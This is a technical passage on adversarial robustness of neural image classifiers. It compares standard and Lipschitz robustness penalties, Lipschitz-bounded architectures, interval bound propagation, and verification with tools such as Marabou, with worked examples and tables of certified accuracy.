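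TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and his co-authors published in 2019, comes closer to SR. It applies the cross-entropy to the clean image and adds a separate term for the largest difference between the clean and perturbed probabilities in the ball. This difference is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same. If a network's output is wrong but constant in the ball, the first term therefore penalizes the error and the second term is 0.

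The table applies the three losses to the two handwritten 7s discussed earlier, with the remaining probability on 9.

| Probability of 7 | Cross-entropy after the perturbation | KL term in TRADES | SR penalty, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 83% | 0.19 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 85% to 45% | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| 51% to 91% | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.3 |
| 51% to 49% | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0 |

For the uncertain image, adversarial training would pick the perturbation that lowers the probability to 49%, while TRADES and the SR penalty would pick the one that raises it to 91%.

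TRADES has no δ, so it penalises even the small changes in output that SR allows. A bound on its KL term can still imply SR. If the divergence is at most κ throughout the ball, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in each probability to √(κ/2), so κ = 0.02 implies SR(ε, 0.1) for the probabilities. PGD cannot establish such a κ, because it finds only a lower bound on the maximum divergence over the ball.

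### Where the search finds violations

The ramp min(1, 1000|x|) satisfies SR(0.1, 1) but not LR(0.1, 10). Whether an LR penalty detects the violation depends on where the search ends.

| Distance from the centre | Output change | SR penalty | LR penalty | Ratio of output change to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1,000 |
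| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0099 | 1,000 |

The LR penalty for the ramp peaks at 0.99 at a distance of 0.001 and is 0 at the edge of the ball, so a search that ends at the edge misses the violation. For any function, the LR penalty and the matched SR penalty are equal at a distance of ε because both subtract the same amount there. If every search ends at the edge, training with the LR penalty is therefore the same as training with the matched SR penalty.

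Searches often do end at the edge. The fast gradient sign method, an older alternative to PGD, takes one step of size ε from the centre, so in L∞ it lands on the edge unless the gradient is 0 or the limits on valid pixel values prevent it. PGD can stop earlier, but output changes usually grow with distance. For example, the function min(0.9, 900|x|) + |x| reaches exactly 1 at the edge. A search for the largest output change follows the gentle slope to the edge, where the LR penalty is 0, even though the penalty is 0.89 at a distance of 0.001.

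Searching for the largest LR penalty instead solves this problem when the input is a single number. On the flat part of the ramp, that penalty is 1 − 10|x|, so the search moves inwards. This helps much less for images when distance is measured in L∞, which depends only on the pixel that has changed most. Subtracting 10 times the distance changes the gradient for that pixel alone, unless several pixels tie. The other pixels keep moving in whichever direction increases the output change, and if the network is close to linear, they end at the edge. The L2 distance depends on every changed pixel, so subtracting it would pull them all inwards.

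Even when the search finds a violation, training on it may not make the network Lipschitz robust. Suppose the search on the ramp stops at 0.05, where the LR penalty is 0.5. In the four-unit network that computes the ramp, the gradient of this penalty is 1,000 with respect to the position of the bend and only 0.05 with respect to the output weight that sets the slope. Gradient descent therefore moves the bend inwards. When the bend reaches 0.0005, the flat part has dropped to 0.5 and the penalty at 0.05 is 0. But the slope is still about 1,000, so at a distance of 0.0005 the output changes by 100 times the LR limit.

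Because LR is a standard constraint at every radius, a better method would run separate searches in balls of radius 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, each with a δ of ten times its radius. It would not matter if these searches ended at the edges of their balls. On the original ramp, the second search would already find a violation of 0.5, and one in a ball of radius 0.001 would find 0.99. The drawback is that each added radius needs its own search, which takes more computation.

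### Excess or ratio

The LR penalty measures how far the output change exceeds L times the distance. This excess shrinks near the centre, although the ratio of output change to distance does not. At a distance of 0.00001, the ramp's output change is a hundred times the limit, but the penalty is only 0.0099.

Training can penalise only violations by using max(0, ratio − L), which is the excess divided by the distance. This penalty is 0 at the same inputs as the excess, except at the centre, where the ratio is undefined. It gives much more weight than the excess does to violations close to the centre.

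The division also makes the ratio unstable at tiny distances. Training commonly uses 32-bit numbers, which store a logit of about 10 in steps of roughly 0.000001. At a distance of 0.0000001, a rounding error of one step changes the ratio by about 10, which is the limit in LR(0.1, 10). At the centre, the ratio is 0/0, and an undefined value in the loss can ruin the network in one update. Setting a minimum distance for the search avoids this, but the penalty then misses violations closer to the centre. Adding a small constant to the denominator has a less abrupt effect, but the penalty still fades at distances below that constant.

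Kessler and colleagues used the ratio to train their drone controllers. They adapted PGD to search with the root mean squared error, because the controller outputs a number instead of a class. They took the highest ratio between the training points and the inputs PGD found, and added it to the ordinary error. This penalty does not include L, so it favours a flatter output however flat the network already is. They expected the controller to become smoother but lose some accuracy.

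The choice of the ratio may have mattered less than it seems. If the search ended at the edge, every distance was ε, and the ratio was the output change divided by ε. Minimising it would then have been SR training without a threshold. The ratio helps against steep slopes near the centre only if the search reaches points there.

### No guarantee from sampled inputs

Even if the penalty is 0 at the inputs the search returned, the network may still violate the constraint elsewhere in the same ball, as the toy classifier showed, or around images outside the training data. Training also updates the network after each search, so an input that satisfied the constraint before the update may violate it afterwards.

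An attack can miss many violations that a verifier finds. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci et al., 2026) used DL2 to train digit classifiers to keep the correct class's logit above a threshold for ε = 0.1. A PGD attack found no violation on any test image. On a random sample of those images, a verifier proved the property for 24.2%, found violations for nearly half, and ran out of time on the remaining 29.2%. The experiment did not test SR or LR, but their penalties rely on the same kind of search. A guarantee for either constraint has to come from a verifier or from an architecture that limits L by construction.

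### The choice of logic and loss weight

Work from 2025 and 2026 compares DL2 with other differentiable logics. Fuzzy logics give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and they differ mainly in how they treat "and" and "or". SR and LR contain neither word when written with norms, so the important choice for them is how to convert the inequality into a number. Slusarz and colleagues note that fuzzy logics do not specify how to do this.

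In the 2025 experiments by Flinkow and colleagues, DL2 did better than fuzzy logic for standard robustness on handwritten digits. Networks trained with either logic resisted the attack on about 92% of images, but accuracy was 97.0% with DL2 and 86.3% with fuzzy logic. For Lipschitz robustness on a drone controller, the network trained with fuzzy logic resisted the attack at 93.75% of test points, compared with 71.88% for DL2, but its prediction error was 17% larger. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 64 points, in which case the two networks would differ on 14 of them. Affeldt and colleagues argue that such experiments cannot settle which logic is best, and these two results are consistent with that because they favour different logics.

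The 2026 paper gives a clearer reason to prefer one translation over another. DL2 cuts its loss off at 0, so the gradient is zero wherever the constraint holds, and gradient ascent on this loss has no direction to follow there. Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which the paper introduces, and a logic adapted from Signal Temporal Logic (STL) both keep the negative values. For the threshold on the correct logit, the verifier proved the property for 93.4% of images with either logic, compared with 24.2% for DL2. This property is a single inequality, so the way each logic translates "and" cannot explain the difference.

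Without the cut-off, however, the SR loss would become ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − δ. Subtracting a constant does not change any gradient, so training with δ = 1 or δ = 10 would give the same network. In LR, L would still affect which input the search finds, but not how the network changes in response to that input. A sensible compromise might be to search without the cut-off but keep it for the update, so that training does not penalise changes in output that the user allows.

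The loss weight can matter as much as the logic. In the toy example, the gradient with respect to the classifier's four weights has a Euclidean length of 0.40 for the cross-entropy and 0.14 for the unweighted penalty. A loss weight of 2.9 would make these lengths equal, while Casadio and colleagues' value of 0.2 makes the penalty's gradient about 14 times shorter than the cross-entropy's. In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues replaced the fixed value with GradNorm, an algorithm that adjusts loss weights during training. In 2026, they set the weight in proportion to the ratio of the cross-entropy gradient's length to the penalty gradient's length. With DL2, this ratio grows without limit as the penalty's gradient approaches 0, so an implementation needs a cap.

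### Matching the penalties for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of SR and LR training needs δ = εL and the same norms for both. Casadio and colleagues used a δ of 10, which is ten times the matching value. An output change of 5 at the edge of the ball then gives an SR penalty of 0 and an LR penalty of 4. If the LR network turns out more robust, the reason may equally be that its limit is stricter or that its limit is proportional to the input change.

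The norms need checking too. The LR code that Flinkow and colleagues published in 2025 measures both distances in L2, but the search region is a box. For a 784-pixel image and a radius of 0.1, the corners of the box are 2.8 from the centre in L2, so with L = 10 the matching δ at the corners is 28.

Even with matched constants, the same loss weight constrains the LR network more, because its penalty is at least as large at every input. One could choose the two weights so that the networks have equal accuracy on clean images, or try several weights for each penalty and compare the full range of results. Recording how far from the centre each search ended would also help. If nearly all of them ended at the edge, both networks effectively received SR training.

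## Networks built to respect a Lipschitz bound

A penalty for violations covers only the inputs that a search finds. Restricting the weights instead gives the network a known Lipschitz constant L over its whole input space. Brau and colleagues divide this work into building networks whose constant is known and training them to have large margins.

### How the layers' constants combine

As noted earlier, the product of the layers' constants is a valid L for the whole network. For a layer f with constant K₁, followed by a layer g with constant K₂, any two inputs x and x′ satisfy

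‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ K₂ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K₂K₁ · ‖x − x′‖.

Computing the product requires only the weights, but Weng and colleagues warn that the product is often a very loose bound. It can be loose even for a network with two layers.

Let the first layer multiply x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and apply ReLU to both results. Let the second layer multiply the first result by 0.1 and the second by 10. The network returns ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), so its true Lipschitz constant is 1 in both L2 and L∞. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product of the layer constants is 100. Multiplying the constants treats one perturbation as if both layers could stretch it by their maximum factor, but here the second layer shrinks the coordinate that the first one stretched. Ten such pairs of layers in a row still have a true constant of 1, while the product is 10²⁰.

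Errors in the Lipschitz constants of activation functions also multiply across layers. Luo and colleagues note that earlier work gave the sigmoid a constant of 1, although the exact value is 1/4. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, this correction lowers the product of the layers' constants by a factor of about a million.

### Rescaling and projecting the weights

The simplest construction divides each weight matrix by its Lipschitz constant. In the L2 norm, this constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Every layer then has a constant of 1, so the product of the layers' constants is also 1.

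Rescaling a trained network leaves the bound as loose as before. In the two-layer example, it divides each layer by 10, so the network returns 0.01 times its former output. The bound is now 1 and the true constant 0.01, so the bound is still 100 times too large. Margins shrink by the same factor as the bound, so the certified radii do not change. Rescaling helps only if it is applied during training, which can then find weights that bring the true constant closer to the bound.

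Software usually estimates the largest singular value with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. Brau and colleagues point out that this estimate approaches the true value from below. If it is 2% too low in each of ten layers, the rescaled network's constant can be as high as 1.22, and certificates computed for a constant of 1 are too large. Gram iteration, a newer method, avoids this error because its estimate approaches the true value from above.

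*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier based on the product bound, with a machine-checked proof that the bound is correct. According to Brau and colleagues, that project also exposed flaws in the published code for *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of handwritten-digit test images at a radius of 1.58, although an even larger share of them had adversarial examples within that radius.

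### Orthogonal layers

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their L2 length. A stack of such layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and the product bound is exact.

One way to make each weight matrix W nearly orthogonal is to penalize the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix during training. With a suitable step size, each gradient step on this penalty replaces a singular value s of W by s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. Full projection would repeat these steps after every weight update until W is orthogonal. This takes a lot of computation, so implementations stop early, and a Lipschitz constant of 1 is then no longer guaranteed for the layer.

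Parameterisation gives an exact guarantee instead. The optimiser adjusts unrestricted numbers, and a fixed formula turns them into an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, for example, the Cayley transform turns any real number a into a rotation by 2 arctan(a), so a = 1 gives a quarter turn. No real number gives a half turn or a reflection, so the formula misses some orthogonal matrices.

Each training step has to evaluate this formula and differentiate through it. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image, make this harder. Several methods convert the image to frequencies and back in every layer, both during training and when the trained network is used.

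In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid both drawbacks. Their optimiser moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, which adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. They also prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all L2 distances only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image, so LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

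LipNeXt, with a billion parameters, trains on ImageNet in 8.9 minutes per pass through the data. BRONet, an earlier design with 86 million parameters, takes 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt is fast partly because it uses 16-bit arithmetic and a shortened update formula. These make the matrices drift slightly from orthogonality, so the program resets them to exact orthogonality once per pass. Brau and colleagues note that whether L = 1 holds then depends on the rounding in the whole pipeline.

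### Activations that preserve distances

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it maps all negative values to 0, so a ReLU network doesn't make full use of its Lipschitz bound. For example, a ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the product of its layers' constants is then 2, although |x| has a constant of 1. If every layer's constant is limited to 1, a plain ReLU network can't compute |x|.

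The GroupSort activation function sorts values within small groups without discarding any. Its version for pairs, MaxMin, turns x and −x into |x| and −|x|. Sorting only reorders values, so it preserves the norm of each vector, and no layer in the network needs a Lipschitz constant above 1.

Adding the layer's input back to its output also solves the problem. In one dimension, a layer type called CPL can compute x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Adding the Lipschitz constants of the two terms would give a bound of 3, but CPL's formula ties its two sets of weights together in a way that guarantees a bound of 1.

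### Semidefinite bounds

Semidefinite programming can bound the Lipschitz constant of several layers jointly, instead of multiplying the layers' separate constants. Mahyar Fazlyab and his co-authors introduced this method for neural networks in 2019. It uses the fact that if a ReLU unit's input changes by u, its output changes by some p between 0 and u, so p(u − p) is never negative.

In the two-layer example, let x₁ change by d. The first unit's input changes by 10d, its output by p, and the network's first output by 0.1p. Adding 0.02 times the non-negative term p(10d − p) gives

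(0.1p)² + 0.02 · p(10d − p) = d² − (d − 0.1p)² ≤ d².

The first output therefore changes by at most d. The same steps work for the second output, with a weight of 200 instead of 0.02, and the two bounds together prove the true Lipschitz constant of 1.

Semidefinite programming finds the weights by optimising under the constraint that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, this matrix has 884 rows and columns, and solving such problems quickly becomes impractical for larger networks. Layer types such as SLL and Sandwich use formulas that satisfy a semidefinite condition automatically, so training needs no solver. The resulting bounds are for the L2 norm.

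### A guarantee at every input and radius

As shown earlier, a global bound L implies SR(ε, εL) at every centre and for every radius. The bound depends only on the weights, so this holds for test images, damaged images and inputs unlike anything in the training data. A penalty doesn't guarantee this even at the training images.

The bound makes the predicted class robust only if the margins are large. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to 0 within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a margin of only about 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24. Training methods for these networks, such as that of Tsuzuku and colleagues, therefore reward margins large enough for a chosen radius. The choice of radius affects which inputs get large margins, but the SR guarantee also holds at every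 other radius.

### Certified training for one ball

Certified training instead fixes one ball, computes limits on the network's scores within it, and trains on the worst case those limits allow. The most common way to compute the limits is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a box of possible values through the network. At a layer with weights W, IBP multiplies the box's centre by W and its radius by the absolute values of W (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026).

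For the toy classifier at (0.6, 0.3) with an L∞ radius of 0.1, A's logit lies between 1.4 and 3.4, and B's between 1.6 and 2.6. B can lead by at most 0.8, but IBP gives a bound of 1.2 because it combines A's lowest logit with B's highest, which occur at different inputs. The cross-entropy is 0.55 at the centre, 1.17 at the true worst point and 1.46 under IBP. Training lowers the IBP loss, which is always at least as high as the true worst-case loss.

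These limits do not prevent steep slopes inside the ball. The small network 1 − ReLU(1 − 1000·ReLU(x)) is 0 for negative x and rises to 1 at x = 0.001. For x between −0.1 and 0.1, IBP bounds the inner ReLU between 0 and 0.1, and both the outer ReLU and the network's output between 0 and 1. This proves SR(0.1, 1) at the centre 0, despite a slope of 1,000. For the four-unit ramp described earlier, IBP gives a much wider range, from −198 to 200. IBP can therefore discourage some steep networks, but only as a side effect of how their weights are arranged.

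Recent methods combine IBP with adversarial training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) adds the IBP loss to a term that trains the network's predictions on perturbed images to match those of an adversarially trained teacher network on clean images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) matches the two networks' internal features instead of their predictions.

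The IBP term greatly increases the share of images a verifier can certify. On CIFAR-10, De Palma's teacher classified 88.23% of clean images correctly, but a verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 at an L∞ radius of 2/255. The student's figures were 81.55% and 64.4%.

### Certified accuracy in L∞

Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions that provably hold throughout the ball, so it measures neither SR nor LR. The table gives L∞ results that Melis and colleagues collected, with clean accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it. AD-CERT is their own method, and SortNet is a 2022 architecture with L = 1 in L∞.

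| Dataset and L∞ radius | IBP | AD-CERT | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.1 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.25 / 98.53 | 99.01 / 98.14 |
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 98.46 / 93.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 67.72 / 56.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 54.84 / 40.39 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

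AD-CERT leads by 8 points on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius and by 10 on TinyImageNet, while SortNet leads by 4.5 on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, 8/255. AD-CERT's gain of 0.56 points over plain IBP at 8/255 could be noise. When De Palma trained similar networks six times at that radius, the 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy were about 0.4 to 0.5 points either way. SortNet's lead is much larger than those intervals, and De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

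### Certified accuracy in L2

Hu and colleagues report the following L2 percentages for CIFAR-10, without extra training images. AOL is a 2022 method that rescales the weights so they become nearly orthogonal.

| Network | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136M parameters | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet, 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
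| LipNeXt, 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

Each row gives one network's results at three radii, whereas researchers usually train a separate IBP network for each radius. With artificially generated training images, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% certified accuracy at those radii.

On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 52.3% and 40.7%. LipNeXt's certified accuracy was therefore only half a percentage point higher with about 23 times as many parameters, though BRONet had the advantage of extra training data in the form of generated images.

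These percentages should not be compared with those in the L∞ table. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which introduced BRONet, lists BRONet's 70.6% at an L2 radius of 36/255 alongside 62.7% for an IBP-based network at an L∞ radius of 2/255. Neither ball contains the other, because the L2 ball allows a single colour value to change by 36/255, while the L∞ ball allows every colour value to change by 2/255 at once, which is an L2 distance of 111/255.

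### Does a small constant limit accuracy?

Hu and colleagues say that networks with a Lipschitz bound often underfit even small datasets such as CIFAR-100, and the BRONet paper attributes their small margins to limited capacity. Béthune and colleagues argue that requiring L = 1 doesn't reduce accuracy, because dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant leaves its predictions unchanged. These claims can all be true, because the division shows that an accurate function with L = 1 exists, but not that it has useful margins or that a network with a limit on every layer can compute it.

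Large enough GroupSort networks can approximate any function with L = 1 to any accuracy. In 2025, Murari and co-authors proved the same for ReLU networks that add each layer's input back to its output. Brau and colleagues caution that such results cover only functions with a single output, whereas a classifier has one output per class. They also note that the GroupSort proof is for L∞ and doesn't directly carry over to L2.

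Experiments suggest that network size and the amount of training data account for part of the gap. On 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%, and certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy at 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. More data helps with overfitting, but each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy, according to a finding cited by Brau and colleagues.

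The rest of the loss in clean accuracy seems to come from training for large margins, not from L itself. Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt twice on ImageNet, with L = 1 both times. Clean accuracy was 57.0% when they trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% for a radius of 1. On CIFAR-10, AOL likewise has the lowest clean accuracy in the table and the highest certified accuracy at 108/255.

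### Why L∞ is harder

Orthogonal matrices can mix all the pixels of an image while preserving every L2 length. The only matrices that preserve every L∞ length are those that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, so in L∞ a layer that mixes pixels has to shrink some differences.

In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on networks that alternate weight matrices of L∞ constant at most 1 with activations that act on each unit separately, such as ReLU. For some very simple datasets with d input features, no such network can certify an L∞ radius above 1/(2d).

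One such task is to tell an all-black image from the d images with a single white pixel. A short argument gives the limit:

1. An L∞ constant of 1 means that the absolute weights of each unit add up to at most 1. If each pixel in turn changes from black to white, with the others black, the d resulting changes in a unit's output therefore add up to at most 1.
2. The activations do not increase these changes, and the weights in later layers also add up to at most 1, so the same limit holds for every logit.
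3. The gap between the two logits therefore changes by at most 2/d for at least one pixel. This change has to reverse the prediction, so one of the two images has a margin of at most 1/d and a certified radius of at most 1/(2d).

For 784 pixels, the limit is about 0.0006. Yet any two of the images are 1 apart in L∞, and the brightness of the brightest pixel separates them with a radius of 0.5. The obstacle is the limit on each layer combined with activations applied to each unit separately. It is not a small L, because the maximum brightness has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

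Sorting solves the problem because it can find the maximum directly. Zhang and colleagues show that MaxMin networks need many layers for some of these tasks because they compare only two values at a time. Two layers are enough if each unit computes the L∞ distance between its input and a stored vector. SortNet generalises both MaxMin networks and these L∞-distance networks.

An L2 certificate gives only a weak L∞ guarantee. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so certifying an L2 radius of 108/255 guarantees an L∞ radius of only about 1.95/255. BRONet's certified accuracy of 42.5% therefore also holds at that L∞ radius, where AD-CERT certifies at least 65.08%. Under an L∞ attack at 2/255, BRONet kept 68.8% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for the IBP-based network in the same paper. BRONet may therefore be far more robust at that radius than its L2 certificate can guarantee. At 8/255, it kept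 only 21.0%, while IBP-based networks kept about 35%.

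## What verifiers and experiments have found

A network without a built-in Lipschitz bound may still satisfy SR or LR around particular images, but proving it takes a verifier, which either finds an input that violates the constraint or proves that none exists. For ReLU networks, programs such as Marabou do this with linear inequalities, so the user must first write the constraint in that form.

### Encoding the constraints

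In L∞, a violation of SR has to meet three conditions:

1. Every pixel is within ε of its value at the centre: x̂ᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ x̂ᵢ + ε.
2. The outputs follow from the pixels by the network's own equations.
3. Some output j breaks the limit: fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x̂) > δ or fⱼ(x̂) − fⱼ(x) > δ.

The outputs at the centre are fixed numbers, found by running the network once. With ten logits, condition 3 consists of 20 inequalities, and SR holds if none of them can be satisfied together with conditions 1 and 2.

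LR is slightly harder to write, because its limit depends on the distance from the centre. In L∞, that distance is the largest of 784 absolute values. One extra variable, t, makes it unnecessary to work out which pixel changed most:

1. 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, and −t ≤ xᵢ − x̂ᵢ ≤ t for every pixel.
2. The outputs follow from the pixels, as before.
3. For some output j, fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x̂) > Lt or fⱼ(x̂) − fⱼ(x) > Lt.

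These conditions require t to be at least the distance, and they still identify violations correctly when they allow a larger t. A larger t only raises the limit, so it cannot create a false violation, and setting t to the exact distance reveals every real one. For example, the toy classifier violates LR(0.1, 9). At (0.55, 0.35), A's logit has fallen by 0.5 at a distance of 0.05. This drop is within the limit of 0.54 given by t = 0.06, but t = 0.05 is also allowed, and the drop exceeds its limit of 0.45.

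For a 784-pixel image, Lipschitz robustness needs one more variable than standard robustness and the same number of inequalities on the pixels. L2 distance involves squares, so linear inequalities cannot express either constraint exactly.

Some verifiers still cannot handle this version of LR because each pixel's lower and upper limits depend on t, another input, whereas in SR they are fixed. Kessler and colleagues point out that not every verifier accepts conditions that relate one input to another, and they describe Marabou as one of the most general tools. Condition 3 also combines an output with t. If a verifier accepts only outputs in that condition, one extra ReLU unit per layer can carry t to the output layer, because t is never negative.

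### Proving LR with SR checks

A verifier that handles only SR can sometimes prove LR by checking SR at the successively halved radii described earlier. For LR(0.1, 10), SR(0.1, 0.5) and SR(0.05, 0.25) together cover every distance from 0.025 to 0.1. Further halvings cover smaller distances but never reach the centre.

Lipschitz robustness (LR) can be checked exactly in a small region around an input if the network uses ReLUs. In a network with one hidden layer, a unit switches on or off only when its input crosses 0. If that input is 0.5 at the centre of the region and the absolute values of the unit's weights add up to 20, the unit cannot switch within an L∞ distance of 0.5/20 = 0.025. If no hidden unit can switch within that distance, the network is linear there. LR with a Lipschitz constant of 10 then holds in that region if and only if the absolute values of the entries in each logit's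 gradient add up to at most 10.

Two SR proofs and one gradient calculation would therefore prove LR(0.1, 10) at this centre. This test is stricter than LR itself, since SR(0.1, 0.5) allows only half the change that LR allows at the edge. If the radii shrank by a factor of 1.1 instead of 2, SR would allow only about 9% less change than LR, but covering the same distances would take 15 SR proofs instead of two. The method fails if a unit's input is exactly 0 at the centre, because that unit can switch at any distance, however small.

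### Worst-case complexity

Wurm proves that checking SR and checking LR are both co-NP-complete for ReLU networks in L∞. This means that someone with the right hint can confirm a violation quickly, and each problem is as hard as any other with this property. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

The hint lists which ReLU units are on and which are off at the violating input, and which output inequality fails. Once these are fixed, all the constraints are linear, and linear programming can quickly decide whether such an input exists. Wurm uses this list rather than the input itself because the input might take too many digits to write down. A network with 30 hidden units has about a billion on-off patterns, and one with 100 has about 10³⁰. Verifiers are practical only when they can rule out most of these patterns without trying them.

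To show that LR is hard to check, Wurm starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all n clauses, such as "a or b or not c". His network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It returns 0 at the centre of a ball of radius 1/2, where every input is 1/2, and the number of satisfied clauses at each corner. With L = 2n − 1, LR allows the output to change by at most n − 1/2 between the centre and a corner, so a corner violates LR exactly when it satisfies all n clauses.

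The proof must also rule out violations between the centre and the corners. Wurm argues that the output grows linearly from the centre to a corner, but this is not always true for his network. The network adds up the truth values in each clause and caps the sum at 1, so a clause with two true terms reaches the cap halfway to the corner. For example, no assignment satisfies all eight possible clauses on three variables (one for each combination of negations), so LR with L = 15 ought to hold. But halfway to the corner where all three variables are true, the output is 5.5, above the LR limit of 15 × 0.25 = 3.75.

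The theorem still holds, because the network can use the largest truth value in each clause instead of the capped sum. ReLU units can compute this maximum, and the output then grows linearly from the centre of the ball to its edge. Standard robustness (SR) does not need this fix, because it depends only on the largest change in output anywhere in the ball.

Standard robustness and LR are therefore in the same complexity class in L∞. That class describes the worst case, so one of them may still take longer to check on the networks people train in practice. Wurm leaves open whether LR is also co-NP-complete in L1. In L2, his argument about hints fails because the conditions are no longer linear.

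### The 2022 experiment

Casadio and colleagues seem to have made the first direct comparison between training for SR and for LR. They used two ten-class datasets, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs. For each dataset, they trained one network with cross-entropy alone and three with an added penalty, one each for SR, LR and strong classification robustness. To make verification easier, they gave these networks 30 hidden units instead of the 100 they used elsewhere.

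Marabou then checked 200 test images from each dataset, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. The table shows the share of images for which Marabou proved each constraint. The accuracy figures are for the versions with 100 hidden units. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the clothing images.

| Training | SR(0.1, 10) proved | LR(0.1, 10) proved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | At most 1.5% | 0% | 88.2% / 92.4% |
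| SR penalty | 65.8% / 24% | 0% | 88.2% / 93.3% |
| LR penalty | 100% / 97% | 0% | 86.6% / 93.1% |
| Adversarial training | Not checked | Not checked | 85.1% / 83.5% |

The 65.8% cannot be a share of exactly 200 images, because each image would count for half a percentage point. 131 of 199 images rounds to 65.8%, so the figure may leave out one image.

Marabou also checked classification robustness, which it proved for at most 1.5% of images with the cross-entropy network. Training for strong classification robustness raised this share only slightly. The networks trained for Lipschitz robustness did best here as well.

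Despite these low shares, the networks usually withstand random noise. When Casadio and colleagues tried random perturbations, SR held every time and strong classification robustness held more than 98% of the time. Flinkow and colleagues found a similar gap in 2025. For an ordinary digit classifier, SR(0.3, 0.05) held for 85.64% of random perturbations but only 0.49% of adversarial ones.

Casadio and colleagues also attacked the larger networks with PGD. The LR networks resisted both SR and LR attacks better than the SR networks did. However, the paper's appendix reports that adversarial training defended best against SR attacks, followed by LR training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was lower than the cross-entropy network's by 3.1 percentage points on clothing and 8.9 on traffic signs. Marabou did not check any adversarially trained network, so the proofs do not cover the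 method that best resisted SR attacks.

### Is it better to train with the stronger constraint?

Casadio and colleagues conclude that people who want to verify standard robustness should train with Lipschitz robustness because it is the stronger constraint. The improvement from 24% to 97% on traffic signs is far too large to come from the choice of 200 images, but the experiment does not show that it happened because Lipschitz robustness is logically stronger.

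LR guarantees SR only at images where LR holds, and Marabou did not prove LR at any image, so the implication from LR to SR cannot explain the proofs of SR. Training with the LR penalty must have reduced the output changes enough to meet the SR limit, whether or not the networks satisfied LR.

A simpler explanation is that the LR networks trained towards a tighter limit. The δ of 10 used for SR training is ten times the value that matches L = 10, and the verifier tested both networks against δ = 10. The SR penalty is 0 as long as the search finds no change above 10, so SR training leaves no safety margin for changes the search misses.

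Suppose the largest change in a ball is 1.3 times the largest change that PGD finds. If PGD finds a change of 9 on the SR network, the penalty is 0, but the true maximum is 11.7, so verification fails. If PGD finds a change of 3 on the LR network, the penalty still pushes the change down, even though the true maximum of 3.9 already passes verification easily.

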